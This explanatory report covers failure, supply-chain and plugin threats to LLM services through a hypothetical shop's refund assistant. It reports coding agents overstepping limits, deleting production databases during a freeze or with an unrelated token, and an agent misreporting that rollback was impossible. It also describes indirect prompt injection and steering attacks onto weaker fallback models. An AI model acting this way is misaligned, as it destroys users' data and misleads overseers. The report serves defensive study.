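# Model and service failure, insecure supply chains and insecure plugins as threat categories for AI applications

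## The parts of an AI service and the three threat categories

An AI service consists of a model and the software, infrastructure and plugins that deliver it to users. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text that responds to text with text of its own. Few organisations build the whole service themselves. Most rent a model from one company and computers from another, install free software maintained by people they don't know, and connect plugins, which let the model read data or take actions. Any of these parts can fail. A part can also arrive with a flaw or hostile code in it, and a plugin can let outsiders do things nobody intended to allow.

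Security specialists group the ways a service can come to harm into threat categories, then match safeguards to each category. In 2024, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud and AI security, named nine categories for LLM services. Three cover the failures just described: malfunction of the model or service, an insecure supply chain (the third-party code, models, data, hardware and services that go into an AI service), and insecure apps or plugins.

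### A refund request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an online kitchen appliance shop runs a support assistant on its website. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants a refund.

1. The shop's web application receives the message, attaches the customer's login and passes both to an AI gateway. The gateway is software between the application and the model providers. It routes each request to a model and holds the secret keys that the providers accept as proof of a paying account.
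2. The gateway sends the message first to a small model on a machine that the shop controls. An inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests with it, runs this small model. The output is a label, "refund, damaged goods".
3. The application searches a document store for passages that fit the label and finds the shop's refund policy and the manufacturer's warranty. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation: the service fetches text and places it before the model ahead of the answer.
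4. The gateway forwards the shop's standing instructions, the two passages and the message to a large model that another company hosts. The model's output is a structured request to run the refund plugin for this order, for 39 euros.
5. The application runs the refund plugin, which calls the payment company. The model has moved no money. It has produced text, and the application has acted on it.
6. The plugin's result goes back to the model as further text. The model calls for the mail plugin, which sends a confirmation, and then produces the reply that the customer sees.

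The whole exchange takes a few seconds and passes through the work of at least half a dozen suppliers.

| Part | Who supplies it | What the shop controls |
|---|---|---|
| Web application | The shop's developers | Its own code |
| AI gateway | An open-source project | The settings and the version it installs |
| Inference server | Another open-source project | The settings and the version it installs |
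| Small local model | A public model repository | Which file it downloads |
| Hosted model | A model company | The text it sends |
| Document store | A database company; the documents come from the shop and from manufacturers | Its own documents and who may add more |
| Mail plugin | An outside developer, through a marketplace | The permissions it grants |
| Refund plugin | The shop's developers, on top of the payment company's interface | The code and its limits |
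| Servers | A cloud company | The configuration |

The shop wrote only the web application and the refund plugin, and even these depend on other people's code. A dependency is a software package that another program needs to run. The gateway may have dozens, many with dependencies of their own, and the shop's developers have probably never looked at most of them. The shop is what the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) calls an application provider, a firm that builds an end-user product on models.

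The assistant is also an agent, meaning a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through plugins. No programmer specified that it should issue this customer's refund first and then send the mail. The certification company DNV describes agents as more or less autonomous and gives a very similar example, a virtual customer-service agent that handles multi-step transactions.

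### Basic security terms

Security work protects three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024), the CSA document that contains the nine categories, describes how an LLM service can lose each of them. Confidentiality is lost when sensitive information reaches people who have no right to it, as when the assistant's reply to one customer contains another customer's address. Integrity is lost when data or outputs are wrong because someone or something has altered or corrupted them, "maliciously or accidentally". If the refund policy in the document store changes from 30 days to 300, integrity is lost whether an attacker changed the number deliberately or an employee mistyped it. Availability is users' ability to reach the service when they need it. Burke and colleagues count system failures,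 unexpected downtime and deliberate floods of traffic among the causes of its loss.

Four other terms are easy to confuse: weakness, vulnerability, threat and attack. MITRE's *About CWE*, which introduces a public catalogue of common flaws, defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A weakness in this sense is a type of mistake. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific vulnerability in a specific product gets its own identifier from a separate list once it is publicly known. A threat is anything that could harm the service, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to harm it.

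Failing to check whether a user is allowed to do what she asks is a weakness found in all kinds of programs. If the current version of the shop's refund plugin pays out on any valid order number without checking that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that is a vulnerability. The threat is that money goes to the wrong person, and the attack begins when somebody starts entering other people's order numbers. The same gap can also cost the shop money without an attack, if the model swaps two digits of the order number.

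Burke and colleagues distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities in LLMs in a similar way. A model's reliance on statistical patterns in its training data is a weakness, because it can make the model poor at handling nuances of language or spotting hostile inputs. A vulnerability is a specific instance that an attacker can exploit, such as a coding error or a misconfiguration. Other definitions of weakness do not involve an attacker. One of several definitions in the glossary entry for *weakness* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers any defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behaviour.

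A hallucination is false output that a language model presents as fact, such as when the assistant tells the customer about a five-year guarantee that does not exist. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recent studies suggest that this is more than an ordinary bug, because no LLM can learn every function that a computer can compute, so some inputs must produce wrong outputs. The argument does not show how often these errors will occur.

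Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It works because everything in steps 3 and 4 reaches the model as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably separates the shop's instructions from text written by outsiders. In direct injection, the customer types the hostile instruction herself. In indirect injection, the instruction is in something the service fetches, such as a line in the manufacturer's warranty telling the assistant to refund double the price. The security company CrowdStrike points out that if the service has plugins, an attacker may get past the model into the systems behind it.

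### The CSA taxonomy of June 2024

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released the *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* on 10 June 2024. Its aim, according to the publication page, is to align the industry on key terms for LLM risks and threats. A CSA working group also needed fixed terms for a catalogue of safeguards it was about to write. Burke and colleagues developed the definitions through a literature review and meetings of the group, and drew most on an existing NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

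The first of the taxonomy's four elements is a list of assets to protect, in five groups: data, the cloud environment, the model, orchestrated services and AI applications. Orchestrated services sit between the model and the application. They include gateways, monitoring, plugins and agents, so the shop's gateway and two plugins belong in this group. Burke and colleagues describe gateways mainly as protective tools that control access and filter hostile or private content, and they also list plugins for security. But these tools are also software that someone has to supply, and in the example the gateway comes from outside the shop and holds the keys.

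The second element is the life of the service, in six phases: preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, and retirement. The third is impact, meaning the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, with a remark that misuse and loss of privacy could join the list later. The fourth is the list of threat categories:

1. Model manipulation: inputs, prompt injection among them, that evade detection or make the model produce wrong or misleading results.
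2. Data poisoning: training data that someone has tampered with, or that contained errors or biases from the start.
3. Sensitive data disclosure: unauthorised access to information that the service stores or processes, or leakage of it.
4. Model theft: unauthorised access to the model, or copying of it.
5. Model failure/malfunctioning: breakdowns, mistakes and false outputs of the service itself.
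6. Insecure supply chain: openings that come in with other people's components or services.
7. Insecure apps/plugins: openings in the add-ons that work with the service.
8. Denial of service: a flood of requests that shuts out legitimate users.
9. Loss of governance/compliance: breach of laws, industry standards or internal rules.

Each element describes a different aspect of the same event. If the mail plugin leaks the shop's customer list, the asset is the plugin or the data it handles, the phase is delivery, the impact is a loss of confidentiality, and the threat category is insecure apps/plugins, perhaps along with sensitive data disclosure.

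### What the three categories cover

*Malfunction* covers four kinds of cause: software bugs, hardware failures, hallucinations and operational errors. Burke and colleagues do not explain operational errors, but pointing the gateway at the wrong model would clearly be one. The effects they name are disrupted availability, degraded performance and less accurate or reliable outputs. The category therefore includes both a dead graphics card, which stops the assistant, and an invented guarantee, which leaves it running. Slow decline seems to fit as well. In their account of the life of a service, Burke and colleagues describe data drift, in which the inputs gradually move away from the data that trained the model. If the shop starts selling garden tools, the small local model may label messages less and less accurately even though nobody has changed the code.

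*Insecure supply chain* means vulnerabilities introduced through third-party components, dependencies or services. The definition gives two examples, compromised software libraries and compromised hardware. Its general wording covers honest mistakes in someone else's package as well as sabotage, if the mistake creates a vulnerability. For the shop, this category includes the gateway and its dependencies, the inference server, the downloaded model file and the hosted model.

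*Insecure apps/plugins* means vulnerabilities in plugins, function calls (the structured requests of step 4) or extensions that interact with the service. The definition covers both badly made and "maliciously designed" plugins, because either can open a loophole, raise someone's privileges or let an outsider reach protected resources. It also includes risks on both the input and output sides. For example, a mail plugin that reads the shop's inbox passes strangers' text to the model, and the refund plugin passes the model's output to a system that pays out money.

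The mail plugin comes from an outside developer, so it also meets the supply-chain definition. Burke and colleagues discuss plugins under the heading of the AI services supply chain when they describe deployment. The refund plugin, which the shop wrote itself, fits the plugin category more clearly.

The CSA has since renamed the first of the three categories in its AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of controls for AI services, published in July 2025, that ties each control to these nine threat categories. The software-security company ReversingLabs reproduces the new name as "Model/service failure/malfunctioning", while *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) shortens it to "Service Failures". The wider name fits the 2024 definition, which already covered failures within the LLM service and listed hardware among the causes. The newer edition of the matrix, introduced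 in July 2026 in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), still includes a threat mapping.

### Why a malfunction counts as a security threat

The list includes software bugs as well as theft because two of the three properties, integrity and availability, describe the state of the service, whatever caused it. When the inference server crashes, customers cannot get refunds, whether a criminal or a memory fault was responsible. Often the shop's engineers cannot tell which it was for at least the first hour.

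Older risk guidance also covers unintentional failures. The Software Engineering Institute (2010) at Carnegie Mellon University listed hardware and software failures alongside deliberate acts in its taxonomy of operational cyber security risks. According to Rolling Thunder Security's summary, NIST's guide to risk assessment counts equipment and software failures as one of four kinds of threat source, called "structural". The CSA's own list also includes unintentional errors under data poisoning.

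*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) analysed failures of this sort at a single provider of large LLM services and used 156 high-severity incidents to validate its classification. About 60% of the incidents in its data were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts, in which an answer did not arrive within the allowed time. The figures may not carry over to other providers, but they show that the serving software itself can fail and cause serious losses of availability.

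The second reason does involve an attacker, who can exploit a malfunction without having caused it. Language models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices which names come up can publish a malicious package under one of them, and the next developer who follows the model's advice installs it. The software company Red Hat describes this technique in its discussion of hallucinations. If the developer works for the shop, the model's false output has led to a supply-chain compromise.

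An attacker can also cause the malfunction. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists failure or malfunction "through use" among the threats in its AI Exchange, meaning that someone can trigger it by sending inputs to the system. The IAPP reports that altered input, even a nonsensical prompt, can make a transformer, a common type of model, produce false text that the attacker chose in advance. The shop's assistant might then confirm an unjustified refund, and in the log this could look much like an ordinary hallucination.

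## Outages, serving errors and unnoticed loss of quality

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one request to the next, but the service around them changes all the time. Engineers update the serving software, move requests between machines and reword the standing instructions, and any of these changes can break the service even though the model is the same. The shop's assistant might then stop answering, give worse answers without any error message, or show one customer's data to another.

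### When the service stops

On 9 and 10 March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed in seven regions of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for about 20 hours, while the other GPT models there kept working. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), an update had switched on settings that the software running the model did not yet support, so the software could not process incoming requests.

The service answered with HTTP 400, which normally means the request contains a mistake. Microsoft's monitoring treated such codes as customers' errors, and engineers noticed the problem only after 59 minutes. They began writing a fix, then decided three hours later that restoring the old configuration would be quicker. The restoration took until the evening. Meanwhile, a separate fault left the routing system with incomplete data about free capacity, and it sent too many requests to a few regions. Some of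 those requests were rejected with HTTP 429, the code for too many requests, although other regions had room.

Developers at the shop who saw the 400 errors would probably have searched their own code first. The harm a failure does depends on when it happens. If the model fails before it has requested the refund, the customer gets no help and tries again tomorrow. If it fails just after the payment company has paid, she has her 39 euros but no reply, so she may well ask again. A plugin that does not check for earlier refunds will then pay her twice.

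### When answers get worse without an error

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip. It sells access through its own API, which customers' programs send requests to, and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that serve the models, which overlapped in time.

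The earliest was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. (A token is a word or part of one, and the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system spread its load sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

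The error affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request has an independent 0.8% risk of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has about a one-in-three chance of at least one misrouted message. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who had landed on a wrong server tended to stay there and got a run of poor answers. Misrouting was rarer on the two clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

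On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, a feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some people who asked questions in English may have seen Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The errors affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change. Anthropic did not say what share of requests the bug affected.

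The remaining bug, whose history goes back to December 2024, affected how the software chose each next token. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random from the most likely. On TPUs, the software sometimes lost the most probable token because parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 round to the same value in the 16-bit format, but 0.4012 is larger in the 32-bit format. Two parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens first, causing the most probable one to be dropped.

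Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the selection code, which they believed had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests, but again did not say what share of requests was affected. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method.

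Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups all failed to catch the bugs. Anthropic explains that the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and four right answers turn wrong as a result, the score falls by 0.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Tests away from the live system would also have missed the routing error, which is why Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously in production.

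Users noticed the problems, but their reports conflicted because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with an ordinary load-balancing change.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the API and the servers behind it had worked normally, and the problems were in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen. Users found it less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March, engineers released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. It instead cleared the reasoning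 on every later turn, so the model progressively lost the record of why it was doing its current work. On 16 April, Anthropic added a standing instruction limiting most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and engineers withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The lower default was a deliberate decision that the company later regretted, but users could hardly have distinguished its effects from the bug's by the answers they got.

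The 2026 problems would not have affected the shop, because it uses the API. But it could easily make the same mistakes, since it writes its own standing instructions and decides how much of each conversation to send back to the model. The harm would build up slowly. The log would show successful requests while customers got muddled replies and gave up. With plugins attached, a wrong answer can also lead the application to take a wrong action.

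### When one user receives another's data

ChatGPT had a failure of this sort on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes it to a fault in an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache, a fast store of user data. The library reused its connections, so if a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and the next request could pick it up. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and the user got an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the user got a reply that looked valid but contained someone else's data.

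A change to OpenAI's servers at one o'clock that morning caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other users' chats. Payment details, including the last four digits of card numbers, may have been visible for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window, though OpenAI believed that extremely few people's data was actually seen. The company took ChatGPT offline, fixed the library with its maintainers, and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it.

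Such a check is needed because the harmful cases produce no error. A rise in errors can suggest that the bug exists, but finding the leak requires comparing the owner of the data with the person logged in. Fixing the software also can't undo the exposure for people whose addresses strangers have already read.

### The availability of parts in series

The shop's assistant can complete a refund only if every part along the way is working. Suppose the gateway and the document store each work 99.9% of the time, the model API, the refund plugin and the mail plugin each 99.5%, and all of them fail independently. The chance that all five are working at a given moment is the product of the five figures:

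0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.983

Over 30 days (720 hours), the assistant is down for about 12 hours, although no single part is down for more than 3.6 hours.

| Arrangement | Availability | Hours down in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway alone, or document store alone | 99.9% | 0.7 |
| Model API alone, or either plugin alone | 99.5% | 3.6 |
| All five in series | 98.3% | 12.2 |
| With a second, independent model provider | 98.8% | 8.6 |
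| With a second provider that shares a fifth of its downtime with the first | 98.7% | 9.3 |

With a second provider of the same quality, the model step fails only when both are down at once. The probability is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025, which comes to about 65 seconds a month. Most of the remaining 8.6 hours come from the two plugins, so a third model provider would save the shop about a minute at most. Queuing confirmation mails until the mail plugin recovers would save as much time as the second provider did, because the refund would no longer depend on that plugin.

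The percentages are assumptions, and real months can be much worse. A customer whose GPT-5.2 requests failed throughout the Azure outage would have had about 97.3% availability in March 2026. Published figures may not help much either, because OpenAI warns in its status page notice *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) that its availability metrics combine all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Plugins also have their own suppliers. Newsbricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 users could not log in to Claude while a separate disruption at Microsoft 365 affected the connections between the two services.

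### Shared causes of failure

Multiplying 0.005 by 0.005 is correct only if an outage at one provider does not make an outage at the other more likely. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had raised error rates from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) attributed the errors to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system had applied routine work to too many network devices and removed the routes that carried traffic into and out of a region.

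OpenAI did not name the provider, but it was almost certainly Azure. Petri's *Microsoft*, an article on Microsoft's own account of an Azure failure that day, gives the same starting minute and the same kind of error for the West US region. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) described a wave of failures at other software companies that depended on the region. The kettle shop could have rented its gateway, document store and two models from four different companies and still lost all of them at 7:44 if all four companies depended on that region.

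As the last row of the table shows, if a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud that both use, the two are down together for about 44 minutes a month instead of 65 seconds. Shared causes do less damage among parts that the service can't run without. If the gateway and the document store fail in the same hour, the shop loses one hour instead of two.

Every request passes through the gateway, so its 43 minutes of monthly downtime remain however many providers the shop adds. Switching from a large model to a smaller one on the same API also gives weak protection. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* cites an incident on 25 October 2026 that affected five Claude models at once. Services from separate companies may also fail together. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September, which a headline in UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major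 outage* (2026) calls simultaneous, though the overlap may have been a coincidence.

TechTrenches recommends having access to the same model through a different company's servers, and notes that two of the three Claude bugs of 2025 never affected Bedrock. However, the backup has to work when it is needed. In February 2026 a transformer failed at an Azure data centre, again in West US. Microsoft reports that the backup generators started as designed, but a control system fault prevented the automatic switch to them, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

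### Fallback models without the first model's safeguards

A fallback model can keep the assistant running but make it less safe. The shop's developers probably wrote and tested their standing instructions with one model. After the problems of 2026, Anthropic decided to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately, because even its own models behave slightly differently. Models from two companies are likely to differ more. The usual model may ignore a line in the manufacturer's warranty that orders a double refund, while the substitute obeys it.

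An outage can also disable filters. The shop might screen customers' messages with a moderation service from its first model provider. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI listed 14 affected components, including its moderation service, in a single API incident. During such an outage, the gateway can still reach the second provider's model, but it has no filter. It must either reject every message or pass messages on unscreened, and the developers need to decide in advance which it will do.

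An attacker who can make the usual model time out, perhaps with an enormous input, can also steer the conversation to the weaker substitute. Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's outage reports describe such a case, so this risk is inferred from how fallbacks work. The developers can avoid it fairly easily by running the same tests on both models and putting the refund limit into the plugin's code, where it applies whichever model is running. Alternatively, they can restrict the substitute to answering questions and hold refunds until the usual model is back.

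### Exhaustion of compute or budget

These failures are all unintended, but an attacker may also make a service fail deliberately. The CSA taxonomy lists floods of requests and other malicious traffic as denial of service, separately from malfunction. Burke and colleagues also include excessive billing quotas among the things that can make a service unavailable, since an attacker can use up the service's budget while its machines keep running.

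In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for LLM applications, which moves this problem from tenth place to sixth under the name "unbounded consumption". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger very expensive computation. A stolen key has the same effect, because its owner pays for the attacker's usage.

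Agents make the asymmetry worse because they usually send all the text so far back to the model at every step. Suppose each step of the shop's assistant adds 2,000 tokens. A six-step refund then sends 2,000 tokens in the first step, 4,000 in the second and so on up to 12,000, for a total of 42,000. If a customer's message traps the agent in a loop of 60 steps, the total is 3.66 million, or about 87 times as many tokens for ten times the steps. At 3 euros per million tokens, the bill rises from 13 cents to 11 euros. Caching would reduce both amounts by making repeated text cheaper. A limit on the number of chat messages does not help, because the customer has sent only one.

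The loop may also be an accident. Eilon Cohen, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that an attacker and a stuck agent both exhaust the operator's budget and slow the service for everybody else. At first the operator sees only rising bills, long waits and rejected requests, and automatic defences can misclassify these symptoms too. TechTrenches reports that, for about fifty minutes on 2 June 2026, a broken rate limiter at OpenAI rejected legitimate requests from its coding tool as excessive. After the network recovered in the outage of 23 July, the cloud provider's denial-of-service protection switched itself on and dropped ordinary traffic, which prolonged the disruption by about three hours. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning also made caching fail, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unexpectedly fast.

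To tell whether a bug or an attack caused the rise in consumption, the operator can break consumption down by account and session, then compare the start of the rise with the times of recent releases. A rise across all customers minutes after an update suggests a bug, while one concentrated in a few new accounts looks more like an attack, though neither pattern proves the cause.

### Canary tests, rollback, spending caps and circuit breakers

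A canary test sends a new version to a small share of machines or users before everyone gets it. It works well for faults that are frequent and obvious. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests will not appear in 45% of 100-request trials, and when it does appear, someone still has to recognise a poor answer. According to Microsoft, the early stages of the GPT-5.2 rollout included too few copies of the model to reveal the mismatch. The Claude routing error began at 0.8% and grew to 16% more than three weeks later because of a different change. The shop cannot run canaries on its provider's updates, but it can send the same questions to the live service every day and monitor the answers.

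Rollback means returning to the last version that worked. It requires knowing which change caused the failure, and it can be slow. On Azure it took almost 15 hours. A rollback also may not last. Two days after the network outage of July 2026, an incompatible configuration disrupted logins and other functions at OpenAI. Engineers rolled it back within an hour (OpenAI, 2026), but a bug in the deployment system kept their block on the bad configuration from working. An automated process then reinstalled the configuration, causing a second disruption.

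Spending caps stop the service, or one user's part of it, when costs reach a limit. They depend on current cost data, which can be missing while the model keeps running. OpenAI's status page reported delayed cost data on 17 November 2026, according to the tracker IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 17 November 2026* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reported that on 1 December the company's usage dashboards and its interface for usage reports failed for about 46 minutes while requests to the models went through normally. A gateway that counts tokens itself before it forwards a request avoids the delay. If the whole shop shares a single cap, an attacker who reaches it shuts off the assistant for every customer. ReversingLabs therefore recommend budgets per user and per session, as well as limits on an agent's steps and plugin calls.

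A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a failing part and tries again after a pause. It can also stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. The hard part is deciding what counts as a failure. A breaker that reacts only to server errors, whose codes start at 500, would have kept sending requests to GPT-5.2 while the 400s came back. One that treats every 429 as a signal to slow down would have kept waiting when OpenAI's rate limiter broke. If a breaker reacts to every error, malformed requests from a few customers can cut off everyone else. The model API returns the ordinary success code for a fluent but worse answer, so the breaker keeps letting requests through.

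## False model output that leads to harmful action

A wrong answer causes harm only when a person or program acts on it. Suppose a customer of the kettle shop wants a refund for a blender, and the model puts "return received" in its structured request although the parcel never arrived. Because the field is correctly formatted, the application runs the refund plugin, which has permission to pay out money and issues the refund. By the time an employee notices that the blender is missing, the customer has spent the money, and the shop can only ask for it back.

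A false model output becomes a security event when software or a person accepts it, an action with real permissions follows, and the damage is hard to undo. The model can state a false fact, such as that a customer's return has arrived when it hasn't. It can also misread an instruction. If an employee asks it to clear the old tickets, meaning archive them, it may delete them. Or it can act outside its authorised scope, for example by changing the payment settings when the employee only asked why a refund had failed.

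These errors need different safeguards. Software can check a claimed return against the warehouse records, but it can't check what the employee meant by "clear". Limits on scope are easier to enforce, because a plugin with no access to the payment settings can't change them, whatever the model produces.

### Invented package names

Researchers call it package hallucination when a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then register the unused name.

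*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, measured how often models make this error. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts were real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers read the install commands in the output and also asked the model twice. They then checked every name against lists from PyPI and npm, the public registries from which developers install Python and JavaScript packages.

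The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

The researchers also repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Repetition makes the attack easier because an attacker can find a recurring name with ordinary programming questions, register it and wait for developers to ask something similar. Restricting the models to their most probable tokens did not help, which suggests that the false name is often the model's most likely answer.

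In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a test of whether anyone installs packages that models have made up. Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. That count includes downloads by mirrors and security scanners, so probably far fewer developers were misled.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the Spracklen study's prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented. The rate for DeepSeek's model, the only one of the five with freely available weights, was 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among leading models. But the best rate is no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's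 3.59% in 2024.

The comparison is approximate because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for lists. The old prompts may also have entered the newer models' training data, which would make those models' rates look too low. Churilov, an independent researcher working alone, lowered his earlier figures by about a fifth, mainly because he had counted some correct import lines as errors.

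Small models can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of its Python package names, compared with 12.6% for a version about five times as large. Spracklen and colleagues measured only 13.63%, over both languages, for what seems to be the same small model. The rate evidently depends heavily on the prompts and the counting method, so a single percentage is a poor guide to what a particular developer will see.

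Churilov's most worrying result is that all five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach customers of four AI companies at once. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names appeared in the registries within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of these packages, and researchers sometimes reserve such names to protect them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

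### Databases and files deleted by coding agents

A developer who installs a package the model made up runs the command herself, but a coding agent can run commands without asking. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025).

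The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. The agent also wrote that it had panicked and ignored his orders. A model produces such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

The model wrongly ran a destructive command during a freeze. The error did damage because an agent doing development work could write to the live production database. The freeze was evidently just an instruction that the software did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

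An even better documented case followed on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). It involved PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder described the incident while the data was still missing (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and Railway gave its own account after recovering the data (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

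Crane's agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it was valid for everything in the account. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the backups also disappeared from view.

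The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

The agent's explanation, which was also only generated text, was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If its token had been restricted to staging, the same wrong guess could not have affected the live database. Railway's API also deleted volumes immediately, while its website kept them for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind.

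Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one didn't make the choice obvious. He listed tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but did not mention a limit by type of action. A token for managing domains in the live environment might therefore have been able to delete the database there.

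More recent models have made similar errors. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after confusing it with a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Some folders in the copied environment were links to the originals. The agent followed these links during a clean-up and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the version history that could have restored them. This account is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

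The security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Cyera sells protection against such damage. Its count can't show how often agents fail because it doesn't include the number of tasks they completed safely.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

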